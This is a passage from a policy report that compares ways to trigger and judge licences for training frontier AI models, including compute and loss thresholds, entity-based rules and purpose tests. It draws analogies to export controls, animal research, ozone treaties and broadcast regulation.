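The number of new models above each threshold also grows each year, so an authority staffed for its first year would soon fall behind. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528, depending mostly on how much companies invest and how many of them compete near the frontier.

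These forecasts count released models, so the number of licence applications could be higher or lower. Kumar and Manning point out that some models would never reach the EU market, while companies that modify existing models might need to be counted too. Both forecasts also depend on outside estimates of training computation, which Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to distrust. If other developers have used less computation than outsiders estimated, the counts for 10²⁶ are too high. The upward trend is more reliable because it comes from rising investment and cheaper chips.

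As computation gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more unremarkable models, and as training methods improve, it may miss a growing number of dangerous ones. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the unremarkable models but also miss more of the dangerous ones.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic supported California's 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers, and its draft federal bill uses the lower number.

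David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected as soon as Anthropic's draft bill became public. In a post of 17 October, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), that leading models use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. On this view, the bill would protect Anthropic from competition.

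McCandlish partly answered this in a statement four days later. He argued that a 10²⁶ threshold would miss capable models. The lower threshold might well affect Anthropic more than most other developers, he said, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds, but he considered that reasonable. Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting its bill as a sacrifice, but its figures are evidence against Sacks's 10²⁷ threshold. Most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below that threshold by at least a factor of ten and so be exempt.

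Sacks's word "eventually" is easier to defend. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million on the assumptions used above, and the price will fall. Kumar and Manning's forecast also suggests that a fixed line at that level would cover well over a hundred models within two years or so. His objection is stronger against a training licence than against the bill he was criticising, because Anthropic's draft requires no routine approval. A start-up can keep working while it publishes a safety document, but it may run out of money if it has to wait for a licence.

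One way to meet the objection is to apply the heavier duties only to large companies, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did. Under that version, a small company that crossed the compute threshold only had to report. But a small company can also train a dangerous model, and falling costs make this more likely.

### The computer export limits of the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States used a threshold of computing power to limit exports of powerful computers, mainly to keep them from foreign weapons programmes. It measured the computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The formula estimated a machine's peak speed from its design and gave less weight to arithmetic on shorter numbers, counting a 32-bit operation as two thirds of a 64-bit one. As with FLOP, officials could calculate MTOPS without knowing how anyone would use the machine.

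The figures didn't last. In 1994 the government raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and exporters needed a licence to sell there above a limit that at first depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military:

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
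|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, with most of the increase in the last two and a half. Ordinary business machines kept catching up with the limit, and it made little sense to require a licence for something that foreign buyers could get from many sellers. Buyers could also exceed the limit by linking several permitted machines together. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure that suited modern machines better.

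Congress made the system slower to adjust. Under a 1997 law, exporters had to notify the government before they shipped a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and the President could raise that level only after waiting 180 days. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. If AI training became six times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 2.4 in 180 days.

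The comparison is limited because the export rules covered machines that anyone could buy, while a training threshold covers what a developer does with them. The MTOPS limits also faced pressure only to rise, as desktop computers got faster, and officials raised them each time. An AI authority would hear the same argument from companies like those Sacks has in mind, but it would sometimes need to lower its threshold, as Anthropic now proposes. Lowering it is much harder politically because it brings in developers who had been exempt. A statute that sets a numerical threshold should therefore let the authority raise or lower it, as the EU Act already does.

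### Choosing the developer as the trigger

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies most likely to build dangerous models instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. Whether the rules applied would depend on a fact about the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. Epoch AI also mentions regulating organisations as an option, because it avoids arguments about which computation to count.

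A threshold based on a company's spending would cover a large developer whether it improved its models through pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation, and the developer could not avoid it by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. Spending also appears in company accounts, which auditors already examine. This kind of threshold suits duties that apply to a whole company, such as security against theft or rules for using its own models internally.

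A threshold that selects companies is less suited to licensing individual training runs, because a large laboratory starts a great many runs, most of them small experiments. If every run needed permission, the authority would receive more applications than it could handle, and research would slow drastically. The law would therefore still need some measure of the run, most likely computation, though the threshold could be low because it would apply to only a few companies.

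The other weakness is that the trigger could miss newcomers. In the earlier example, the cost of an equally capable model fell from $67 million to $11 million in a year. A company with $11 million to spend would be far below any trigger meant for the largest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best while the most dangerous models come from the companies that spend the most. That seems true of the most advanced models, but it may not be true of models that match last year's frontier.

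### A line that moves with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds set relative to the largest training run so far. They estimated that a threshold covering every run within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. A licensing authority could handle a steady number of applications much more easily than one that keeps rising.

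A relative threshold stops covering some models as the largest training runs grow. Suppose the largest run is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 4 × 10²⁵. The example model, at 4.8 × 10²⁵, needs a licence. When someone completes a run of 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 10²⁶ and an identical model no longer needs one. But if the model could help someone make a biological weapon before, it still can. A relative threshold makes more sense for abilities that matter because they are new, or because defenders have had no time to prepare, than for a danger that stays the same however capable other models become.

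Nobody outside the companies knows the size of the largest training run, and Anthropic's disclosure shows how wrong outside estimates can be. The authority would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish the resulting threshold so that developers could tell whether to apply.

A legislator could instead set the threshold by how close a model's capability is to the frontier, for example by requiring a licence for any model expected to score within a set margin of the best one. That would account for efficiency gains, but someone would have to forecast the score before the model is trained.

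### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure that lies between computation and capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of one half. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so researchers often call the loss "log-perplexity".

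Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports some of the figures OpenAI released. GPT-3.5 measured about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and Pachocki places the first transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to cross agreed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

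Pachocki had a shared commitment in mind rather than a licensing law, but a legislator could adapt the idea by requiring a licence for any run that the developer expects to finish below a certain loss. Developers can forecast loss before training and track it during the run. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss threshold accounts for better pretraining methods. A model that reaches a loss of 0.75 is treated the same even if a new method got it there with a sixth of the computation.

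This matters because pretraining loss has begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate and would take under five months at the new one. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

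Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't capture the capability added by reinforcement learning, and he uses OpenAI's models as evidence. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, and scores only 137. A limit between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 at nearly identical loss. Mowshowitz similarly reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining hardly advanced in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss threshold just below GPT-4's would have missed most of the progress between those models.

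Lorica (2026) summarises two of the objections, both about incentives, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The first is that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The second is that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) develop the second objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, arguing that improvements a company discovers but is not allowed to use would pile up, and progress would jump if somebody stole them or the limit was relaxed. They still favour the proposal because a delay is worth something even if some of the lost progress returns later.

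A legal threshold would also need one scale for every developer, but each company now measures loss on its own data. Even on the same text, loss per token depends on how a company divides words into tokens. If one model's tokens average four characters and its loss is 0.8 per token, it loses 0.2 per character. Another model with three-character tokens and a loss of 0.6 per token predicts the text equally well but looks much better per token. Davidmanheim raised this problem about Anthropic, which uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was easy. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could readily build a shared test set.

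Deliberate manipulation would be harder to stop. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this, but a company could also choose training data that worsened the measured loss more subtly, with little harm to the abilities it cared about, and then claim good technical reasons for the choice. To under-report computation, by contrast, a developer has to hide or miscount the work of thousands of chips.

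Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measurements: a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check them. The first two cannot be measured until there is a model to test, so they cannot decide who must apply before a run starts. The third could, because a developer can measure it on the research it is already doing, but nobody has yet proposed a number for it that a statute could use.

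### Writing the trigger

Missing a dangerous training run is worse than requiring an application for a harmless one. The developer of a harmless run above the threshold loses time and money on the application, but the authority never examines a dangerous run that falls below it. This is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the process quick for applicants, for example with a short form and a deadline after which permission is automatic unless the authority objects.

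On the present evidence, 10²⁵ FLOP is a better starting threshold than 10²⁶, provided that the count includes the computation used for reinforcement learning, the starting model and any teacher models. Developers with very large AI budgets could face a lower threshold, since they have the staff to apply and the most advanced methods. For small companies, being able to leave the process quickly matters more than the exact threshold. The authority should also ask every applicant for its expected loss. Expected loss would be a poor trigger on its own, but over a few years the authority could use the figures to track how much capability a given amount of computation produces and decide when to change the threshold.

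## Defining the permitted purposes, and who judges them

If the authority grants or refuses licences according to purpose, the statute must describe the purposes that qualify and name somebody to judge each application. Older laws have used a closed list of purposes, a test of necessity, or a broad phrase such as "the public interest", and all three have been in use long enough for there to be a record of how they worked.

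### A closed list: animal research in Britain

British researchers need a licence for any programme of work that may cause pain or distress to a living vertebrate. Under the original *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, the Home Secretary could license a programme only for one of seven purposes. These included treating disease, protecting the natural environment, forensic enquiries and education outside primary and secondary schools. They also included advancing knowledge in the biological or behavioural sciences, which covers most of what a university biologist might want to do. The version in force since 2013 is more explicit and lists "basic research" first.

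Almost any serious experiment fits somewhere on the list, so approval depends mostly on the inspectors' later assessment. They grade the likely severity of each procedure as mild, moderate, severe or "non-recovery", meaning the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. They then judge whether the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment justifies the suffering, and whether the researchers could use fewer animals or none. For work on primates, or work graded severe, they must also arrange a review after the programme ends. Research on great apes is not allowed, however valuable it might be.

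Licensing an animal experiment involves weighing its benefit, which depends on the stated purpose, against its harm, which depends on what will happen to the animal. A vet can therefore grade the severity of an operation on a mouse without believing the applicant's claims about curing cancer. An AI authority that borrowed this method would need its own severity grade, and the obvious candidate is a forecast of the model's dangerous abilities. So the authority would still have to assess capability, even if it copied the best-known purpose-based regime.

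Few people make these judgements. The Home Office's Animals in Science Regulation Unit had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time licensing inspectors at the end of 2024. That year the unit granted 472 new project licences and 905 amendments, or about 168 approvals per inspector. By law, inspectors have 40 working days to handle an application, or 55 if it is complex. They send novel or contentious projects to an independent committee for advice.

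The Home Office almost never refuses an application for animal research. It turned down one in the four years from January 2021, according to a ministerial answer, UK Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2025). The minister added that refusals are a poor measure of rigour, because each institution's own ethics body reviews an application first, and inspectors send weak ones back for changes. That is fair, but it also means outsiders cannot tell how often the list of purposes has stopped a project. The Royal Society of Biology reports that British animal use in 2024 was the lowest since 2001, but cautions that funding and research priorities affect the total, as well as better methods.

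### A necessity test: chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, instead bans the production of certain chemicals and then allows exceptions for "essential" uses. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it is "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of ..." and there is no acceptable alternative that is technically and economically feasible. Even then, users must keep emissions to a minimum, and nobody may make more of the chemical if recycled stock would do.

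A company must go through its government, which nominates the use to the treaty bodies. An international panel of technical experts advises, and all the member governments decide together at their annual meeting. In the United States, companies apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over a year ahead and later receive individual allowances, according to EPA's *Essential Uses of CFCs for Metered-Dose Inhalers*.

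The main essential use was the asthma inhaler, which used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to push out the drug. When developed countries gave up CFC aerosols in 1996, patients had no replacement inhalers, according to VATIS Update's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016). EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)603* (1998) puts the world's use of CFCs in inhalers at about 10,000 tonnes a year for 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each. Nobody disputed that patients needed inhalers, so the argument was about alternatives, which chemists and doctors could settle drug by drug. The member governments later tightened the rule by requiring any country that wanted more CFCs to file a plan for phasing out inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol, the common reliever drug, according to a later paper from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

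For methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, the governments wrote a looser test. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use is "critical" if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and no feasible alternative exists. The use need not be necessary for health or the functioning of society, and a strawberry grower's losses can be enough. The table gives the amounts the governments allowed, from UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* and the report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2024).

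| Year | CFCs, essential uses (tonnes) | Methyl bromide, critical uses (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | Ban not yet in force |
| 1998 | 11,989 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2000 | 8,367 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2002 | 7,134 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2004 | 7,720 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2005 | 3,321 | About 16,050 |
| 2006 | 2,039 | About 13,410 |
| 2007 | 1,928 | 9,161 |
| 2008 | 937 | 6,990 |
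| 2009 | 682 | 5,255 |
| 2010 | 2,488 | 3,572 |
| 2011 | 1,263 | 2,343 |
| 2012 | 908 | 1,261 |
| 2013 | 696 | 611 |
| 2014 | 532 | 484 |
| 2015 | 258 | 745 |

The rises in 2010 and 2015 probably occurred because the bans reached developing countries in those years, and those countries then needed their own exemptions. CFC exemptions ended after 2015. By 2025 the only remaining methyl bromide request was for 2.85 tonnes, to be used at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada. That June, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of the gas on soil before planting, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025), a Farms.com notice.

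This is the most successful of these purpose tests, though strict judging seems to have played a modest part. Between 2005 and 2013, member governments approved 86 to 95 per cent of what the United States requested each year, according to EPA figures. Over the same period, American requests fell from 39 per cent of the country's baseline to 2.5 per cent. The exemptions shrank mainly because applicants asked for less as substitutes arrived and the ban stayed in place. Some growers may also have been using up old stock, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel suspects that about 1,000 tonnes remain unreported. Fumigation of goods in quarantine has a separate exemption.

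Several of the conditions behind that success are missing in AI. The damage from methyl bromide depends on the tonnage, so a small exemption does little harm, whereas a single licensed model can be copied. Substitutes made the chemicals less necessary each year, but demand for better AI models keeps growing. Speed is another difficulty, since EPA says each round of critical-use decisions took up to three years. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency considered earlier, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 216 in three years.

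### An open standard: American broadcasting

In the 1920s, American radio stations transmitting on the same frequency in the same town constantly drowned each other out, so Congress passed a licensing law in 1927. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over licensing in 1934, grants a broadcasting licence if that would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Congress never defined the phrase, so the commissioners, whom the President appoints, decide what it means, and the courts mostly defer to them. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, largely because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one.

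An open standard such as "the public interest" can cover conduct that no legislator thought to list. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, kept supporters of civil rights off the air in the 1950s and 1960s. The FCC kept renewing its licence until 1969, when a federal appeals court held that the record could not support a finding that renewal served the public interest. A closed list of broadcasting purposes written in 1927 would have included news, so WLBT would have satisfied it by broadcasting news.

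The disadvantage is that almost any fact about an applicant can become relevant. When several companies wanted the same frequency, the FCC compared their merits in hearings that could last for years. In the 1980s it replaced hearings with lotteries for most mobile telephone licences. The lotteries attracted about 400,000 applications, many from speculators who had no plan to run a telephone company. One group won the licence for Cape Cod and soon sold it for $41 million.

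### From named services to power limits

For most of the twentieth century, a spectrum licence specified the service as well as the frequency. A company with a television channel could not use it for telephone calls, even if calls were in greater demand. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government could sell rights to frequencies and let buyers find the best use. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in 1994.

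Auctions and flexible use are separate reforms, although they arrived at about the same time. An auction changes who gets the licence. The government could auction a channel that the winner may use only for television. Flexible use removes the service from the licence and leaves technical limits in its place. Under the FCC's rules for the mobile telephone licences of the mid-1990s, the holder could offer nearly any mobile service, but a typical base station could radiate no more than 1,640 watts. The holder also had to suppress stray signals outside its own band by at least

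43 + 10 log₁₀ *P* decibels,

where *P* is the transmitter's power in watts. A one-watt transmitter needs 43 decibels of suppression, which leaves about 50 millionths of a watt. A hundred-watt transmitter needs 63 decibels, which leaves the same 50 millionths. The neighbour gets the same protection whatever the power of the transmitter, and an engineer can measure it without knowing whether the signal carries a sermon or a video game. This is about as close as an old regime comes to a capability-based licence.

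The evidence on what the country gained is fairly good. Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley estimated in 1991 that the FCC's slowness in licensing mobile telephones cost Americans about $86 billion. When the FCC let television stations sell their frequencies to mobile companies in 2016 and 2017, the buyers bid $19.8 billion and the stations accepted about $10 billion, which suggests that the old restriction had kept the frequencies in a less valuable use. But the auctions themselves may have contributed less to the gains than people think. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, compared 28 national mobile markets and found large benefits where operators had more spectrum and more competition. Those benefits generally outweighed any efficiency gain from selling the licences.

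Prices also leave out the loss to a viewer without cable whose local station disappears. Technical limits, meanwhile, depend on engineers correctly predicting what people will build. In the 1990s Nextel bought up licences meant for taxi and lorry dispatch and used them to build a mobile telephone network. Its many low transmitters interfered with police and fire radios on nearby channels, often while obeying every limit in the rules. The FCC ordered the band rearranged in 2004, and the work took until 2021. People drafting AI rules can expect similar surprises from a capability threshold designed around one year's models.

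### Political pressure under an open standard

Broadcast licensing never moved fully to technical limits. Stations must still meet the public-interest standard to keep their licences, and officials have been tempted to use it against critics. On a White House tape from September 1972, during the Watergate investigation, President Nixon said the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon contested the licences of the company's two Florida stations, which the company kept after an expensive fight.

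The case of Jimmy Kimmel in 2025 moved faster. Kimmel, who presents a late-night comedy show on ABC, had made remarks about the political reaction to the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. On 17 September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, discussed the remarks on a podcast and mentioned broadcasters' duty to serve the public interest. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said, and suggested that if the companies didn't act, the FCC would have more work to do. Within hours Nexstar, which owned many of the local stations that carry ABC, announced that it would drop the show. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival for $6.2 billion. ABC suspended Kimmel the same day and brought the show back on 23 September, after a public outcry that included some Republican senators.

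Carr denied having threatened anyone's licence, and the companies may have had their own reasons, since many viewers were angry with Kimmel. But the FCC made no formal decision, so a court had nothing to overturn. Although the law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts, Carr could cite an open standard, and at least one company had a strong reason to heed him because it was awaiting an approval.

A frontier developer would be more exposed to political pressure than a television station. A station renews its licence every eight years, while a developer would need a new training licence for each large run, perhaps several times a year. If the test for a licence were "public benefit", an official could hint at almost any time that a chatbot's answers about the President were hurting the company's chances of getting the next one.

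### Constitutional limits on licensing AI

American courts would probably allow some form of AI licensing. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that requiring developers to get approval before training or releasing a model could survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, so both have reason to hope that such laws are valid, but they are careful about where the risks lie.

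In the 1990s the US government required Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court held that the program was speech, because Bernstein used it to communicate with other researchers. An appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. The case never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher think that a model's parameters resemble object code, since people don't discuss a trillion individual numbers, but that the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms engineers write to train a model. An authority could therefore find it easier to control a training run than to stop a scientist from publishing the method behind it. Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing research to be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show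 a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

They think Congress would have to create the scheme by statute, because courts no longer let agencies find such large powers in old laws. They also advise regulators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that a refusal does not violate due process. Their main practical worry is that agencies make rules slowly.

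A purpose test would raise problems beyond those of requiring approval in general, because some purposes are themselves expression. An authority that refused to license a model for writing campaign speeches or for religious instruction would be judging the value of speech before anyone had spoken. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a case about a civil rights march without a parade permit, the Supreme Court held that a law requiring permission to speak needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". "Public benefit" does not meet that requirement. The Court upheld the FCC's standard in 1943 because frequencies were scarce, but that reasoning applies poorly to AI, since one company's training run does not interfere with another's.

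Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, thinks that any approval before release gives officials leverage over developers, even if the test is of capability rather than purpose. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) imagines an administration that first asks for guardrails against cyberweapons and later asks a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The paper's main example is China, where regulators came to withhold approval until models matched "core socialist values".

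Loesel is right that capability review leaves discretion. Officials have to choose the tests, set the pass mark and decide whether the safeguards are adequate, and the unpublished American framework for releases shows how much of this they can keep secret. But if the authority publishes its test, a developer that fails can repeat it with an independent laboratory and take the results to court. A developer refused a licence because of its model's purpose can't do this, because no experiment will show that a model for translating novels is worth more to society than a model for selling shoes. Capability review needs a published test with a fixed pass mark to narrow discretion considerably, since the word "danger" on its own barely limits what officials can decide.

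### "Intended purpose" in the EU's AI Act

Europe first tried to regulate AI by purpose and later had to add capability as a criterion. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The draft banned a few uses outright. It classed others as high-risk and attached heavy duties to them, in fields such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. The same statistical method would be high-risk when used to rank job applicants but not when used to recommend films.

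This suited products built for one job. But a general-purpose language model has no single intended purpose, and its provider could truthfully leave recruitment out of the instructions while employers used the model to sort job applications. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council proposed that offering a general-purpose system should not, by itself, bring a provider under the Act. Whoever adapted the system for a high-risk purpose would have to comply instead. That would have made small companies responsible for models they could not inspect.

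The Council reversed this in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its text placed high-risk duties on general-purpose systems that customers *might* use for high-risk purposes. But it exempted providers who, in good faith, excluded all such uses in their instructions, so the wording of the instructions could still determine which rules applied. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for providers of what it called foundation models, regardless of how the models were used.

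The final Act of 2024 uses both approaches. It still classifies finished systems by intended purpose, but general-purpose models have their own chapter. That chapter defines them by the wide range of tasks they can perform, puts extra duties on those with "high-impact capabilities", and contains the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act therefore regulates a company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model according to the tool's purpose, and the model's developer according to the model's capabilities. This history is strong evidence against relying on purpose alone for frontier models, because the EU's legislators began with that approach and spent two years trying to extend it to cover such models before they gave up.

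### Purpose limitation for models

Some scholars think Europe gave up too soon on regulating AI by purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, would bind each model to the purpose for which people supplied its training data. They borrow the idea from data protection law, which requires an organisation that collects personal data to state why and to use the data only in ways compatible with that reason.

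Their example is a university hospital that trains a model to recognise depression from recordings of patients' voices. The patients agreed because they wanted better treatment. An insurer then buys the model and runs it on the voices of people who phone for a quote. The callers never gave the hospital any data, and if the hospital made the model properly anonymous, selling it breaks no data protection rule. The danger is real, since a company sells software for spotting depressed job applicants by voice, according to *AI models*, an interview with the two scholars on the German news site heise online.

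Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. Under the rule for models, a developer may train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Under the rule for datasets, anyone who trains a model must be able to prove why the data was first collected and must keep to that purpose. Developers of models with high-risk secondary uses would register with a supervisory authority. A summary of a related paper, Mühlhoff's *New preprint*, calls for democratic control to identify which purposes are beneficial.

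The scholars acknowledge weaknesses in the rule they borrow from data protection law. The organisation that wants to reuse data judges for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Patients often give "broad consent" to research in general. Once an organisation makes data anonymous, the original purpose no longer restricts how anyone uses it. A licensing authority could fix the first weakness by judging compatibility itself.

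The proposal makes good sense for the hospital's model, since a depression detector has an identifiable use and group of people who trusted the hospital. It fits frontier models badly, because their training text comes from millions of web pages, books and programs that people wrote for purposes as different as selling bicycles, arguing about football and explaining a tax form. No single purpose covers all of that text on a strict reading, so nobody could train a general-purpose model, while a loose reading would allow a purpose such as "communication", which rules out nothing.

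### Exemptions for narrow AI in treaty proposals

Advocates of an international halt to frontier AI also need a way to spare useful systems, and they have proposed two different ones. One is in a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's governing body could authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and for other fields that its director considers safe. Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty combines a general ban with exemptions that an international body grants by field.

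The limit is low enough for the exceptions to matter. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, used about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the limit. The company would presumably apply for an exception under medical technology. But protein design can help people make poisons as well as medicines, and EvolutionaryScale itself removed some data on viruses and toxins before training the version it gave away. The governing body could not tell from the field alone whether the exception was safe.

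In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, defines the exemption by the properties of the system. He proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training. Below that cap, the strictest rules would apply only to systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence, and a system that lacks at least one of these would face lighter rules. A protein model would qualify for the lighter rules because it can do little besides work on proteins, regardless of who wants it or why. Evaluators can test for these properties, although "wide" and "high" need definitions, and a very capable narrow model may still be dangerous in its own field.

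### A sample purpose clause

The difficulties are easier to see in an actual text. A drafter who took the list from Britain and the necessity test from Montreal might write:

> The authority may grant a training licence only if it is satisfied that:
>
> (a) the applicant will train the model for treating disease, repairing security flaws in software, or basic research; and
>
> (b) no available model would serve that purpose adequately.

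Paragraph (a) is far too broad. A company could truthfully call nearly any large training run basic research into how machines learn. A model for repairing security flaws would also be useful to an attacker. A company with one hospital among a thousand customers could say it was training its model for the treatment of disease.

The drafter could insert "only" before "for", so that a licensed model may serve no purpose outside the list. The clause would then be too narrow, because it would exclude every general-purpose model, including one that a hospital might want for explaining a diagnosis in the patient's own language. The list also leaves out teaching, translation and aids for blind people. The drafter could easily add these, but each addition would give later applicants another heading to apply under.

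The effect of paragraph (b) depends on how "available" and "adequately" are interpreted. If "available" includes a competitor's model, a newcomer can rarely show that it needs to train its own, and the clause protects companies that already have models. If "adequately" means as well as anyone could wish, no existing model is ever adequate, since a better one might always find a better drug. The experts on inhalers could answer this sort of question because they knew what an inhaler had to do, but medical research has no such end point.

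Splitting the decisions between different judges would help somewhat. The legislature could decide which purposes belong in paragraph (a), while an expert panel advised on paragraph (b), with published reasons and a right of appeal. This would keep an official from deciding, one applicant at a time, whether advertising justifies training a model. But the wording would still be a problem, because a drafter who wants to permit a protein-design model and exclude a general-purpose model marketed for medical use has to write something like "a model that can perform no tasks outside the analysis and design of proteins", which is a capability test.

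## Checking whether the stated purpose is true

Developers fill in their own application forms, and they can write "medical research" as easily as "advertising". If only medical research qualifies for a licence, the authority needs a way to tell whether the stated purpose is true. (A developer may also mean what it writes and change its mind later, which calls for different safeguards.) Economists have worked out when an unchecked statement is credible, and courts and agencies have spent decades testing statements of purpose, with mixed results.

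### What an unchecked claim is worth

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then makes a decision that affects them both. When the two want different things, the sender never reveals the exact fact. At best the message gives a range in which the fact lies, and the ranges get wider as the conflict of interest grows.

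Suppose the public benefit of a training run lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The authority wants to give each run an amount of support, such as a share of scarce electricity, that matches its benefit, but the developer always wants 0.1 more. If developers reported exact figures and the authority believed them, a developer whose run was worth 0.5 would report 0.6. The authority would learn to subtract 0.1, developers would add more to compensate, and soon the authority could learn nothing from the figures.

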